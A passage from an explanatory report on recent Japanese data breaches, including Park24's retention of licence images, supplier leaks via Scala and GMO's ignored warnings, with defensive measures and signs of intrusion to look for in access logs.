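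| Test support systems and interfaces | Intruders reached Korean customers' data through a loan brokers' service and staff apps | The company has to act on the results |
| Install updates faster | JPCERT/CC found attackers scanning for known weaknesses | No supplier issues an update for a mistake in a company's own website |
| Strengthen logins | Attackers used weak passwords on administrators' pages | SQL injection can bypass a login |
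| Limit what suppliers hold and can reach | Customer data from Daiwa Securities and Citizen Watch leaked from Scala | A supplier's failure can still halt the client's business |
| Delete data no longer needed | Park24 lost data belonging to former members | The company still has to protect the data it keeps |

Faster updates would probably have prevented a good share of the Japanese breaches. Macnica's researchers could classify the cause of only a few leaks. Just over half of those involved flaws in products or shared software, although updates may not have been available in every case.

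"Supplier access" can mean that a supplier can log in to a client's network, where the client can restrict what the supplier reaches. It can also mean that a supplier, like Scala, holds clients' data on its own systems, so the client has to limit what it sends.

Park24 changed how long it keeps licence images, which it had stored throughout a person's membership and for seven years afterwards. The company at first attributed this to record-keeping duties under corporate tax law, but 岡田 (2026) noted in *タイムズカー、退会者の免許証画像も「7年」保存していた理由 パーク24に聞いた* that the law gives no basis for keeping licence images. 梅林 (2026) reported in *タイムズカー、退会後も7年間保管していた免許証画像を全削除へ 約660万アカウント分の漏えい受け* that Park24 said on 16 October it would delete each new image after checking the registration. ケータイ Watch's *タイムズカー情報漏えい、“お見舞金”3000円支払いへ 本人確認書類は全削除* (2026) reported that the company also promised to delete all existing images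 by the end of the month.

That was probably the most useful change either company made. Encryption may still protect the copied images, but Park24 could not rule out that someone would decrypt them one day. Deleting an image before the intrusion would have prevented the intruder from copying it and saved the company up to 3,000 yen.

The Macnica specialists suggested that companies first check about a month of access logs for signs of a break-in, then look further back if anything seemed wrong. 井上 lists warning signs including a surge in error messages, attempts to open files that don't exist, and a burst of requests from one address to the interface behind an app. An unusual number of successful requests is also a warning sign, because an intruder copying records through a badly designed interface may cause no errors.

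Cyber Security Cloud observed an attacker who spread requests over hundreds of IP addresses. A company that checks one address at a time can miss such an attacker. It would have a better chance of noticing the traffic by counting all requests to each page.

News On Japan's *GMO President Apologizes Over Cyberattack* reports that GMO's own specialists, GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae, warned of problems in the service about two years before attackers broke into it. GMO had not acted on those warnings, so more testing would not have been enough. In November the company was using AI to review security across its businesses. The review may find new faults, but a deadline for each repair, and a manager with the authority to take the service offline if staff missed it, would have addressed the failure to act more directly.
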